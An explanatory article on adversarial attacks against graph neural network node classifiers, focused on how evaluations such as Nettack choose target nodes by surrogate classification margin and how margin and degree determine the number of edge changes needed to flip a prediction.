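# Choosing Target Nodes by Surrogate Classification Margin in Attacks on Graph Node Classifiers

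## Background: node classifiers, targeted attacks and the classification margin

Node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node of a graph when only a few nodes are labeled. Nodes can be accounts in a social network or proteins in a cell, but the usual test case is a citation network, where nodes are scientific papers and edges are citations. Cora, one of the most common, has 2,708 machine learning papers and 5,429 links. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics, such as neural networks, theory or probabilistic methods, and its features record which of a fixed set of keywords it contains (*Graph Signal Processing*, 2020). *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained a classifier on Cora using the labels of 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, and the classifier had to infer the topics of the other papers from their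 keywords and links.

The unlabelled papers are in the graph during training, with their words and citations. Researchers call this the transductive setting. An attacker who tampers with the citations of a test paper therefore also tampers with the training data.

### How a graph convolutional network classifies a node

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), remains the standard node classifier. Ten years later Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, still describe its two-layer form as the most commonly used variant:

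$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The formula works from the inside out.

- $X$ is the table of features, with one row per paper.
- $W^{(0)}$ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each row of keywords into a shorter row of hidden features.
- $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows.
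- ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
- The second $\hat{A}$ mixes neighbours once more, and $W^{(1)}$ converts the result into one score per class.
- Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Row $v$ of $Z$ holds the class probabilities of paper $v$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Training adjusts the two weight matrices until the labelled papers receive high probabilities for their true topics.

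The matrix $\hat{A}$ encodes the graph. It is built from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever a link joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Adding a self-loop to every node makes each paper one of its own neighbours. Each entry is then scaled by the degrees of the two papers, so the entry for linked papers $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where the degree $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, not counting the self-loop.

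Much of the model's accuracy comes from this matrix. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 56 per cent accuracy for a two-layer network without the graph and 80 per cent for a two-layer GCN, so changing the edges can reduce the classifier's accuracy considerably.

Suppose paper $v$ has three links, and each of its neighbours has three as well. In the sum for $v$, the paper and each neighbour have a weight of 1/4. Now add a link from $v$ to a paper $w$ on a different topic, which also had three links. Paper $w$ gets a weight of 1/5, the weight of $v$ drops to 1/5, and the weight of each old neighbour drops to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. So the false citation adds words from a different topic and reduces the weight of the evidence that supported the old prediction. In the second layer, it also adds the words of $w$'s neighbours.

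The change also affects the papers around $v$, because $v$ now has different hidden features and a smaller weight in their sums. In a network with $k$ layers, a node's prediction depends only on nodes within $k$ steps, a property that Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) call locality in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. With two layers, a changed link can alter predictions only up to two steps from either of its ends. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) showed in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* that, under a simplifying assumption about the ReLU units, how much each node within range influences a prediction follows on average the probabilities of a $k$-step random walk from the node being classified. A paper that $v$ can reach only through a heavily cited hub therefore has little influence on the prediction for $v$.

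### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack algorithm that exploits this dependence on neighbours. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that paper. The **target node** is the node whose predicted class the attack tries to change. The **victim model** is the classifier on which the attack's success is finally measured.

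An attacker often has no access to the victim's parameters, and so trains a stand-in, the **surrogate model**, and plans the changes on that. The Nettack surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step, which collapses the two weight matrices into one:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right)$$

Because the surrogate has no nonlinearity, the algorithm can compute exactly how any single change would shift the surrogate's scores for the target. It applies the best permitted change, recomputes, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. Mafi and colleagues still treat this linearised model as the standard surrogate. Evaluators also use a surrogate to rank nodes when deciding which ones to attack.

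The allowance is the **budget**, written $\Delta$: the number of edge or feature changes that the attacker may make per target. If $A'$ and $X'$ describe the graph after the attack, the constraint is

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Nettack counts one new citation the same as one altered keyword toward its limit on changes. To keep the changes unnoticeable, it also requires the graph's degree distribution to stay close to the original and lets a paper gain only keywords that plausibly occur alongside the ones it already has.

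A **direct attack** changes the target's own edges or features, while an **influencer attack** changes only other nodes and relies on the GCN to propagate the effect to the target. In Zügner and colleagues' examples, a direct attacker buys followers or rewrites the content of a website, while an influencer attacker hijacks the accounts of the target's friends or sets up a link farm. Direct attacks are far more effective. On their version of Cora, with a budget of the target's degree plus two, a retrained GCN still classified 67 per cent of the targets correctly after an influencer attack through five neighbours, and 1 per cent after a direct attack.

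Attacks also differ in timing. In an **evasion** attack, the victim trains on the clean graph, then makes its prediction on the altered graph with its parameters fixed. In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker alters the graph first, and the victim trains or retrains on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more realistic test in the transductive setting, where the altered nodes are part of the training data.

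They also regard it as harder, and Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, agree that a fixed model is easier to attack. Measured rates do not always follow that order. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran Nettack with a budget of one change against four undefended models on three citation networks. The average misclassification rate, the share of targets the victim gets wrong after the attack, was 27.8 per cent under evasion and 32.5 per cent under poisoning. One likely reason is that retraining is partly random, so a node close to the boundary between two classes may change predicted class with little help from the attacker.

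### Targeted and global attacks

The attacks described so far are **targeted** attacks, sometimes called local, which are aimed at one node and have a separate budget for it. A **global** attack has one budget for the whole graph and is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) proposed the first global poisoning attack on node classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses "targeted" more narrowly, only for changes to edges at the target itself, which excludes influencer attacks. In other areas of machine learning, "targeted" often means that the attacker wants one particular wrong class, but here any wrong class counts as a success.

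Local and global attacks have budgets of different scales. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed their local attacks as many changes as the target has edges, and their global evasion attacks 5 per cent of all edges. On a graph the size of Cora, a local attack on a paper with four links could make four changes, while a global attack could make about 270.

A study that attacks forty targets normally runs forty separate attacks, each starting from the clean graph, whereas a global attacker has to settle on a single altered graph. The separate attacks can conflict, because the attack on one paper may need a link that the attack on another must avoid. A targeted success rate of 90 per cent therefore does not mean that one attacker could get 90 per cent of the nodes misclassified at once. Schuchardt and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for robustness certificates, which are proofs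 that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. On Citeseer, another citation network, a certificate that assumed one shared graph and took locality into account raised the number of feature changes it could certify, on average, from 7 to 351.

### The classification margin

Some predictions are much closer to tipping over than others. The usual measure of this is the **classification margin**, the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. For a node $v$ with true class $y$,

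$$M_v = Z_{v,y} - \max_{c \neq y} Z_{v,c}$$

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. When computed from probabilities, it ranges from −1 to 1. The example below uses invented figures for a paper whose true topic is neural networks, and assumes for simplicity that there are only three topics.

| Prediction | Neural networks (true) | Theory | Probabilistic methods | Margin on probabilities | Margin on logits |
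|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83 | 2.55 |
| Narrowly correct | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 − 0.41 = 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 | −0.61 |

Among the other classes, only the most probable one affects the margin. A paper with probabilities of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 has the same top probability as the narrow case in the table, but its margin is 0.17 instead of 0.04.

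The last column uses logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the confident case gives ln(0.90/0.07) = 2.55. Zügner and colleagues plan their attack on logits and report the outcome in probabilities, while Mujkanovic and colleagues use both versions of the margin as attack objectives. The two versions always have the same sign because softmax doesn't change which class comes first. Mafi and colleagues treat the choice between them as immaterial for their purposes.

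However, the two margins are sure to rank different nodes in the same order only when there are two classes. With three classes, a paper with class probabilities of 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01 has a larger probability margin than a paper with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 (0.27 against 0.25) but a smaller logit margin (0.56 against 0.69). A study that picks the nodes with the highest margins may therefore pick different nodes depending on which margin it uses. Probability margins also bunch together near 1. With two classes, top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 give probability margins of 0.98 and 0.9998, but logit margins of 4.6 and 9.2.

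A node's margin also depends on the model. Zügner and colleagues targeted only nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, but the victim GCN classified just 90 per cent of them correctly on the clean Cora graph. For the other 10 per cent, the margin was positive under the surrogate and negative under the victim before any attack.

### Why studies attack only a few dozen nodes

Ideally, an evaluation would attack every test node and report the share whose predictions flipped, but for most attacks this takes too much computation. Each target requires its own search for harmful changes, and under poisoning at least one new victim model must be trained on each altered graph. Zügner and colleagues used forty targets on each of five random splits of the data and retrained ten times per attack, for a total of 2,000 trained models for one attack on one dataset. Doing the same for the roughly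 2,200 papers in an 80 per cent test set of Cora would require about 108,000 models.

The search slows down as graphs grow. Ngo and colleagues timed Nettack with a budget of one change. It took about 20 seconds for 50 targets on Cora and seven minutes for 50 on PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers. On OGB-arXiv, which has 169,343 papers, a single target took about 21 minutes. At that rate, attacking every paper once would take more than six years.

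Studies attack a sample of nodes, most often the forty nodes of the Nettack paper, half of them chosen for their extreme margins. The reported success rate depends on which nodes are in the sample. For example, an attack with a budget of one edge might change the predicted class of every node with a margin of 0.04 and of none with a margin of 0.83. The same attack on the same victim model and graph would then have a success rate of 100 per cent on a sample of such low-margin nodes and zero on a sample of the high-margin ones.

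## Drawing the target set: the Nettack rule and its alternatives

Zügner and colleagues explain how they chose their forty targets in one short paragraph of the Nettack paper. Ngo and colleagues call the rule a de facto standard, but the paragraph omits several details, so two studies that follow the rule can attack quite different nodes.

### The procedure step by step

1. Keep only the largest connected component of the graph, which is the largest group of nodes in which a path of edges joins every pair.
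2. Label a random 20 per cent of these nodes, and use half of them for training and half for validation. The other 80 per cent are the test nodes.
3. Train the surrogate on the training labels, and stop when its error on the validation nodes starts to rise.
4. Discard the test nodes that the surrogate misclassifies.
5. Sort the remaining test nodes by their classification margin.
6. Take the ten nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty more at random.
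7. Go back to step 2 with a new random split, until there are five target sets.

The largest connected component in the version of Cora that Zügner and colleagues used has 2,810 papers, so step 2 gives 281 training, 281 validation and 2,248 test papers. The five target sets have 200 places in total, but a paper can appear in more than one set because the test sets overlap heavily.

Step 1 removes nothing from PubMed, which is a single component, but it shrinks the more common version of Cora from 2,708 papers to 2,485, and Citeseer from 3,327 to 2,110, a loss of more than a third. The discarded papers mostly have few links or none. A GCN averages over few neighbours when it classifies such a paper, so an attacker needs few false links to outnumber the real ones. An evaluator who skips step 1 can expect more easy targets among the test nodes.

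Step 3 uses the linearised GCN, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The graph part, $\hat{A}^2X$, has no learned weights, so the evaluator can compute it once, before training. Row $v$ of the result is a weighted sum of the keywords of paper $v$ and of all papers within two steps of it. Training only has to find $W$, which has one column of keyword weights per class. In effect, the surrogate is a logistic regression on smoothed keywords, and its margin in logits has a simple form:

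$$M_v = [\hat{A}^2X]_v\,(w_y - w_c)$$

Here $w_y$ is the column of $W$ for the true class and $w_c$ the column for the highest-scoring other class. Suppose only two keywords matter. After smoothing, paper $v$ has a value of 0.5 for "neural" and 0.1 for "theorem". For "neural", the true class's weight is 4 higher than the other class's, and for "theorem" it is 3 lower. The margin is 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 in logits, which with two classes is a difference of 0.69 between their probabilities. A paper gets a high margin when its own words and those of the papers around it are typical of its class.

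Step 4 is necessary because the attack is meant to move a prediction away from the true class, and that has already happened if the surrogate predicts another class. For the remaining nodes, the predicted class is the true class, so an attacker who does not know the true labels could plan the same attack.

### A small example

The table below shows steps 4 to 6 applied to twelve test papers with invented margins. The scaled-down groups contain two high-margin papers, two low-margin papers and four random ones. The last column gives each paper's margin on a separately trained victim model, which is not used in the selection.

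| Paper | Margin on the surrogate | Result of the selection | Margin on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | High-margin group | 0.93 |
| B | 0.95 | High-margin group | 0.88 |
| C | 0.91 | Random group | 0.96 |
| D | 0.84 | Not drawn | 0.79 |
| E | 0.76 | Random group | 0.82 |
| F | 0.63 | Random group | 0.55 |
| G | 0.52 | Not drawn | 0.66 |
| H | 0.38 | Random group | 0.21 |
| I | 0.09 | Low-margin group | 0.31 |
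| J | 0.03 | Low-margin group | −0.12 |
| K | −0.08 | Discarded in step 4 | 0.05 |
| L | −0.41 | Discarded in step 4 | −0.36 |

Papers K and L drop out because the surrogate misclassifies them. Of the ten that remain, A and B have the highest margins and I and J the lowest. The evaluator then draws four of the six papers in between, in this case C, E, F and H.

The high-margin nodes, which Zügner and colleagues describe as "clearly correctly classified", are used to test whether an attack can overturn the model's confident predictions.

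The low-margin group contains the easiest targets and is most useful as a check. If an attack fails even on these nodes, the attack or its code probably has a fault. Success on them is only weak evidence of a strong attack, because retraining alone can change some of their predicted classes.

The random group is the only one from which an evaluator can estimate the success rate for correctly classified nodes in general. If the surrogate classifies 85 per cent of the 2,248 test papers correctly, about 1,910 papers remain after step 4. The ten with the highest margins and the ten with the lowest together make up about 1 per cent of those papers but half of the forty targets. A success rate over all forty is therefore an average weighted by the group sizes the evaluator chose, rather than by how common such nodes are in the graph.

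### Choices that the rule leaves open

Zügner and colleagues do not specify whether they sorted the nodes by logit margin or probability margin. When they plan an attack, they ignore the softmax because its normalising term is the same for every class of a given node and cancels out of the difference between two log-probabilities. That works for comparing possible changes to one node, but sorting compares different nodes, and with more than two classes the two margins can order them differently.

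In the low-margin group, the top two classes have nearly the same probability, $p$, and the probability margin is roughly $p$ times the logit margin. If two of these nodes have the same logit margin, the one with the smaller $p$ will therefore tend to have the smaller probability margin.

Suppose a paper's top two classes each have a probability of about 0.5 and its logit margin is 0.10. Its probability margin is then about 0.05. If another paper's top two classes each have a probability of about 0.2 and its logit margin is 0.15, its probability margin is only about 0.03, even though its logit margin is larger. Sorting by probability margin therefore tends to fill the low-margin group with papers for which the model spreads its probability over many classes.

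The evaluator must also decide how many models to train for the ranking. Random starting weights and the stopping point can change the margins a little even for the linear surrogate, and usually more for a GCN with ReLU. Zügner and colleagues describe training only one surrogate per split to choose the targets.

Averaging the margins of several surrogates would make the extreme groups more stable. If the random part of a margin is independent from run to run, averaging over nine runs cuts its typical size to a third. The evaluator then needs a new definition of "correctly classified", which could require a positive average margin or, more strictly, a correct prediction in every run. The stricter definition removes nodes whose predicted class changes between runs without any attack, most of which would otherwise have been in the low-margin group.

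A larger decision is which model to use for ranking the nodes. If the evaluator uses a surrogate, the same forty nodes are the targets for every victim model, so a difference between two victims cannot come from the choice of targets. However, each victim may misclassify some of these nodes even before the attack.

Ngo and colleagues rank nodes using the victim model instead. For each split, they choose the victim's hyperparameters on the validation nodes, train it on the clean graph and draw targets from the test nodes it classifies correctly. In an evasion test, the victim therefore classifies every target correctly before the attack. But each victim has its own target set, so if an attack succeeds less often on one victim than on another, the first may be more robust, or its targets may be harder to attack.

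A compromise is to draw targets from the nodes that the surrogate and all the victims classify correctly. All victims are then tested on the same nodes and start with a misclassification rate of zero, at least before any retraining. However, this excludes the nodes on which the models disagree, which are probably among the easiest to attack, so success rates would be lower than for a set drawn from all the nodes that any one victim classifies correctly.

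### Why extreme nodes are less extreme on another model

In the example table, the average margin of the two high-margin papers falls from 0.96 on the surrogate to about 0.91 on the victim, while that of the two low-margin papers rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. This is regression to the mean. A node's margin depends partly on the node, such as how typical its words are, and partly on accidents of the particular model and training run. The nodes with the highest margins tend to be those where both are favourable. On a second model, the node's own contribution stays much the same, but the accidents are different.

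A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Assume that margins have the same mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on both models, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. With a linear relationship, the expected margin on the victim for a node with surrogate margin $m$ is

$$\mu + \rho\,(m - \mu)$$

and individual nodes scatter around this value with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.65, $\sigma$ is 0.30 and $\rho$ is 0.8. A node with a margin of 0.98 on the surrogate has an expected margin of about 0.91 on the victim. A node with 0.02 on the surrogate has an expected margin of about 0.15, with a scatter of 0.18. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about one in five such nodes has a negative margin on the victim. So the low-margin group is, on average, further from the boundary on the victim than on the surrogate,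 and yet the victim misclassifies some of its members before any attack. Real margins cannot exceed 1 and do not follow a normal distribution, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Zügner and colleagues found such disagreements on all three of their datasets, the third of which, PolBlogs, is a network of political blogs. The table gives the share of targets that each victim misclassified on the clean graph:

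| Victim model | Targets wrong on Cora | Targets wrong on Citeseer | Targets wrong on PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Column Network | 16% | 24% | 8% |
| DeepWalk | 18% | 29% | 37% |

The GCN differs from the surrogate mainly in its ReLU step, and its predictions differ least from the surrogate's. Column Network is another neural network for graphs. DeepWalk is less similar to the surrogate because it ignores node features and learns a representation of each node from random walks. Zügner and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on these representations.

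The low-margin group cannot account for all of the disagreement on PolBlogs. DeepWalk misclassified 37 per cent of the forty targets, or about fifteen nodes. Even if it got all ten low-margin nodes wrong, it must also have misclassified about five from the other two groups.

Zügner and colleagues also break their results down by degree. On the clean graph, the victim misclassified 12 per cent of the targets with one to five edges, 18 per cent of those with six to ten, and none of those with more than ten. The surrogate's and victim's predictions therefore differed only on targets with ten edges or fewer.

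### How DeepRobust implements the rule

Many researchers run Nettack through DeepRobust, an open-source library of attacks and defences. Its guide, *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, refers readers to an example script that selects nodes "as reported in the nettack paper". The selection function, `select_nodes`, settles the open choices as follows.

- It ranks nodes on an ordinary GCN with ReLU, 16 hidden features and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
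- It uses a single training run, unless the caller supplies a model that is already trained.
- It computes the margin from probabilities.
- It considers only test nodes and skips those with a negative margin.
- It draws the twenty random nodes from those left after it has removed the ten highest and the ten lowest, so no node can appear twice.

The first of these choices departs from the original procedure. For planning a Nettack attack, DeepRobust recommends a GCN with ReLU, dropout and bias terms switched off, which matches the paper's linear surrogate. By default, however, `select_nodes` trains another model and uses that one to rank the nodes.

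In a poisoning test, the example scripts use at least three separately trained models: a surrogate for choosing the changes, a second model for ranking the nodes, and a new victim trained on each altered graph. The scripts count an attack as a success if the retrained victim misclassifies the target, without checking whether a victim trained on the clean graph would have classified it correctly.

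The library's script for IG-Attack, an attack that uses gradients to choose changes, runs its evasion test with one model as surrogate, ranking model and victim. All forty targets are therefore classified correctly before the attack.

Each test also calls `select_nodes` separately, so the poisoning and evasion tests can attack different nodes even on the same split. A difference between their success rates may then come from retraining, the different targets, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher can save one list of targets and use it in both tests.

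### Rules in other studies

*Graph Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) keeps the three groups but draws them differently. It tests GIB, a method that trains a classifier to use only as much of the graph and features as it needs. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) replaces the groups when testing SGA, a fast attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target. The table compares these rules with those for five other attacks and defences.

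| Method under test | Target nodes | What the success rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack (attack, 2018) | Ten highest margins, ten lowest, twenty random; a new set for each of five splits | A mixture in which extreme nodes have half the weight |
| GIB (defence, 2020) | The same three groups; only the random group changes between runs | The same mixture, on one fixed split |
| PR-BCD (attack, 2021) | The same three groups, from nodes whose budget allows at least one change | The same mixture, without the nodes of lowest degree when the budget is small |
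| GOttack (attack, 2025) | The same three groups, without repeated random splits | The same mixture, on one split |
| SGA (attack, 2020) | 1,000 random test nodes | The average test node |
| FGA (attack, 2018) | Random nodes, chosen by label | The average node of each class |
| Pro-GNN (defence, 2020) | Test nodes with degree above 10 | Well-connected nodes |

Wu and colleagues used DeepRobust's version of Nettack, but skipped step 1 and kept the full graph. They also replaced the random splits with the standard one, which for Cora has 140 training papers, 500 validation papers and 1,000 test papers. The remaining 1,068 papers belong to none of these sets and could never become targets. They ran each experiment five times, with the same twenty extreme nodes but a new random group for each run. Within a run, they used the same forty nodes for every model so that differences between models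 could not come from the random draw.

This design gives cleaner comparisons between models but covers fewer nodes. Five runs include at most 120 different targets (the twenty fixed nodes and five random groups of twenty), whereas five new sets of forty could include up to 200. The spread between runs comes only from the random groups and the randomness of training. A different split could produce different extreme nodes, but the reported standard deviations do not include that variation.

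Before any attack, the GCN classified only 80 per cent of the targets correctly on Cora, 83 per cent on PubMed and 72 per cent on Citeseer. On Citeseer, that leaves about eleven of the forty wrong, which is more than the number of low-margin targets. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues state that the low-margin nodes must be correctly classified, but don't state this for the random ones. Another is that they used the full graph, and many papers in Citeseer have very few links.

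In the evaluation of PR-BCD, an attack for very large graphs, the pool of possible targets depends on the budget. The budget is a fraction of the target's degree, and a node is eligible only if that fraction comes to at least one change. A target needs at least four edges when the budget is 25 per cent of its degree, but only one when the budget is 100 per cent. The success rates at the two budgets therefore come from different pools of nodes. If success rises with the budget, part of the rise may be due to the low-degree nodes that have joined the pool.

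Recent work still uses the Nettack rule. GOttack, which chooses its changes by the nodes' structural position in the graph, follows it. Ngo and colleagues object that the GOttack experiments did not use different random splits, so the results may depend on one particular division of the nodes. In their own 2026 benchmark, they keep the three margin-based groups of ten nodes each and add two groups chosen by degree.

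Li and colleagues dropped the groups and drew 1,000 test nodes at random. They otherwise followed the Nettack setup, using the largest connected component with 20 per cent of the nodes labelled. On Cora, the 1,000 targets are about half of the test nodes, whereas the Nettack rule's forty would be 2 per cent. SGA is fast enough to make such a large sample practical. In their timings on PubMed, a direct Nettack attack took about 40 seconds per target and SGA took 0.02 seconds. For 1,000 targets, Nettack would therefore need about eleven hours and SGA about twenty seconds, not counting the time to retrain the victim models.

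The success rate on a random sample is simpler to interpret than the rate on the Nettack set, because it measures how often the attack works on a test node picked without regard to its margin. But Li and colleagues appear not to have removed the nodes that were misclassified before the attack. On the clean graph, their five victim models classified 71 to 72 per cent of the targets correctly on Citeseer and 82 to 84 per cent on Cora. One of the five has the same form as the surrogate, and it did no better than the rest. If they had kept only the nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, this victim should have scored close to 100 per cent.

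Without the filter, the targets include nodes that were already misclassified before the attack, which changes how to interpret the accuracy after it. On Citeseer, the attack lowered accuracy from about 72 per cent to 4 per cent, so at least 28 per cent of the targets needed no attack. In the Nettack procedure, accuracy would start at 100 per cent on the surrogate and somewhat lower on the victim. Comparing misclassification rates from the two designs therefore requires knowing the accuracy on the clean graph.

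Ngo and colleagues report that the evaluation of FGA, an attack that follows the gradient of the model's loss, used random targets chosen by label. They add that the evaluation code is not public, which makes the exact draw hard to reproduce. If the evaluation used the same number of nodes from each class, small classes would be overrepresented. Cora has 818 papers on neural networks and 180 on rule learning, so a paper on rule learning would be about four and a half times as likely to become a target as one on neural networks. Such a sample can show whether some classes are easier to attack than others, but its overall success rate does not measure the rate across all papers.

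Pro-GNN is a defence that learns a corrected version of the graph while it trains the classifier. Its evaluation selects targets by degree alone, using the test nodes with more than ten edges. Such nodes are unusual in a citation network. Li and colleagues report an average degree of 4.1 in the largest component of Cora and 3.5 in that of Citeseer. On Reddit, a network of posts from the discussion site, the average degree is almost 100, so the same threshold would select a very different group. Some of the selected nodes may already be misclassified unless the evaluator also checks the margins.

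Some researchers instead draw their targets from degree bands, for example nodes with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10 and 15 to 25 edges. With equal numbers in each band, they can report how the success rate changes from band to band. An average across the bands would again give rare, well-connected nodes more weight than they have in the graph. To estimate the rate for the whole graph, the evaluator would have to weight each band by its share of the test nodes and add bands for the degrees that the list skips.

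## Why margin and degree decide how many changes a target needs

Margin and degree both affect how hard a node is to flip, and the way Nettack plans its changes shows why.

### The surrogate loss and the greedy step

Nettack tries to raise a quantity that Zügner and colleagues call the surrogate loss. For a target node $v$ with true class $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,y}$$

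The attack's loss is the surrogate's classification margin in logits with the sign reversed. A target with a margin of 1.7 starts with a loss of −1.7, and the surrogate misclassifies it once the loss is positive. The attack therefore has to raise the loss by more than the clean margin.

Nettack covers this distance greedily. Until the budget runs out, it computes the loss that would result from each permitted change to a link or keyword, with the weights $W$ held fixed, and makes the best change. On Cora, a direct attack scores thousands of possible links per step. The search is still fast because one new link alters only a few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. Keyword changes are even simpler to score because the loss is linear in the features as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same. The effect of a keyword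 is then its node's weight in $\hat{A}^2$ times the difference between the two classes' weights for that keyword.

Zügner and colleagues compared these exact scores with gradients, which many other attacks use to choose changes. The gradients often estimated the scores poorly and sometimes had the wrong sign, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a link can only be present or absent.

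On Cora, the average loss turned positive after about three changes when the attack could alter both links and keywords. Changing links had more effect than changing keywords, and the rest of this section is mostly about links.

A greedy search can miss a pair of links that work well together if neither is the best choice alone. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*. With a fixed victim model and a budget equal to each target's degree, a greedy attack flipped 93.6 per cent of 1,000 random test nodes of Cora. A version that kept the ten best combinations at every step, and chose from a larger pool of links, flipped 96.8 per cent. On PubMed the difference was less than half a percentage point.

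### How far one change moves the margin

To see how the number of changes depends on margin and degree in a simplified model, suppose a classifier has one layer and scores a node by averaging equally over the node and its $d$ neighbours. Each of these $d+1$ nodes has a score gap, its own score for the target's true class minus its own score for a competing class. The target's margin $m$ is the mean of these gaps, so the gaps add up to $(d+1)m$.

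Now an attacker links the target to $k$ new neighbours, each with a gap of $-g$. The margin becomes

$$\frac{(d+1)\,m - k\,g}{d+1+k}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the margin turns negative when

$$k > \frac{(d+1)\,m}{g}$$

The table gives four cases with $g = 1$.

| Target | $m$ | $d$ | $(d+1)m/g$ | Insertions needed | Margin after one insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, few links | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.35 |
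| Confident, many links | 0.8 | 20 | 16.8 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Uncertain, few links | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Uncertain, many links | 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.05 |

Margin alone is an incomplete measure of how hard a node is to flip. The confident paper with two links and the uncertain paper with twenty both need three insertions, but ranking nodes by margin puts the confident paper near the top and the uncertain one near the bottom. Papers with the same margin can need from 3 to 17 insertions.

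The first insertion lowers the margin by $(m+g)/(d+2)$, and each later one by less. For the confident paper with two links, the margin goes from 0.8 to 0.35, then to 0.08 and finally to −0.10. Fang and colleagues' results for one Cora paper show a similar pattern on a real GCN. The best single link lowered the probability of the true class by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47. The drop in probability levels off partly because a softmax probability cannot fall below zero.

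The value of $g$ depends on which nodes the attacker can link to, and it can differ between wrong classes. Suppose a paper with three links has a margin of 0.5 over the runner-up class and 0.6 over a third class. If the most harmful nodes available have a gap of −0.45 for the runner-up and −1 for the third class, the attacker needs five insertions to reach the runner-up but only three to reach the third class. The margin is defined by the runner-up, so in this case it is measured against the class that takes more insertions to reach.

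This seems to happen in practice. In Fang and colleagues' greedy attack on Cora, only 31 per cent of the inserted neighbours belonged to the target's second most probable class. On PubMed, where each paper has only two wrong classes, the figure was 89 per cent.

### What the simplified model leaves out

A two-layer GCN also takes in the neighbours of each new neighbour. Suppose every paper in a two-layer version of the averaging model starts with three links, and the attacker links the target to a paper on another topic whose neighbours are all on that topic too. Papers on that topic then have a combined weight of 1/5 in the target's score, the same as in the one-layer model. If the attacker instead links the paper to one of the target's neighbours, the weight is only 1/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. This is one reason why influencer attacks need more changes than direct ones.

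**Symmetric normalisation.** In a GCN, the weight of a new link also includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{d_u+1}$, where $d_u$ is the inserted neighbour's degree after the link is added. The factor is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, for a neighbour that had one link before the attack, and $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, for a hub that had 48. Linking the target to one such low-degree neighbour therefore does about as much harm as linking it to four such hubs with the same score gap.

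Fang and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer GCN, low-degree targets are easier to attack and low-degree inserted neighbours have more influence if every false link carries equally harmful information. They then ranked possible links by this weight multiplied by the dissimilarity of the two nodes. Adding the top-ranked links all at once, without recomputing anything, flipped 75 per cent of the Cora targets, compared with 90 per cent for Nettack. This simple rule therefore accounts for most of Nettack's success, at least when the budget equals the target's degree.

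**Deletion.** In the averaging model, removing a neighbour with a gap of $h$ takes $h$ off the sum, just as adding a neighbour with a gap of $-h$ does. But an attacker can remove only $d$ links, and the target's own features remain. If the paper with two links has a gap of 0.8, and so do both its neighbours, removing both links leaves its margin at 0.8. Similarly, for a related model, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, could guarantee the predictions of many more nodes against an attacker who could only remove links than against one who could also add them.

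**Retraining.** In a poisoning attack, retraining can change both $m$ and $g$ after the attacker has chosen the links. An attacker can allow for this by pushing the target beyond the boundary. To reach a margin below $-\gamma$ in the averaging model, the number of insertions must satisfy

$$k > \frac{(d+1)(m+\gamma)}{g-\gamma}$$

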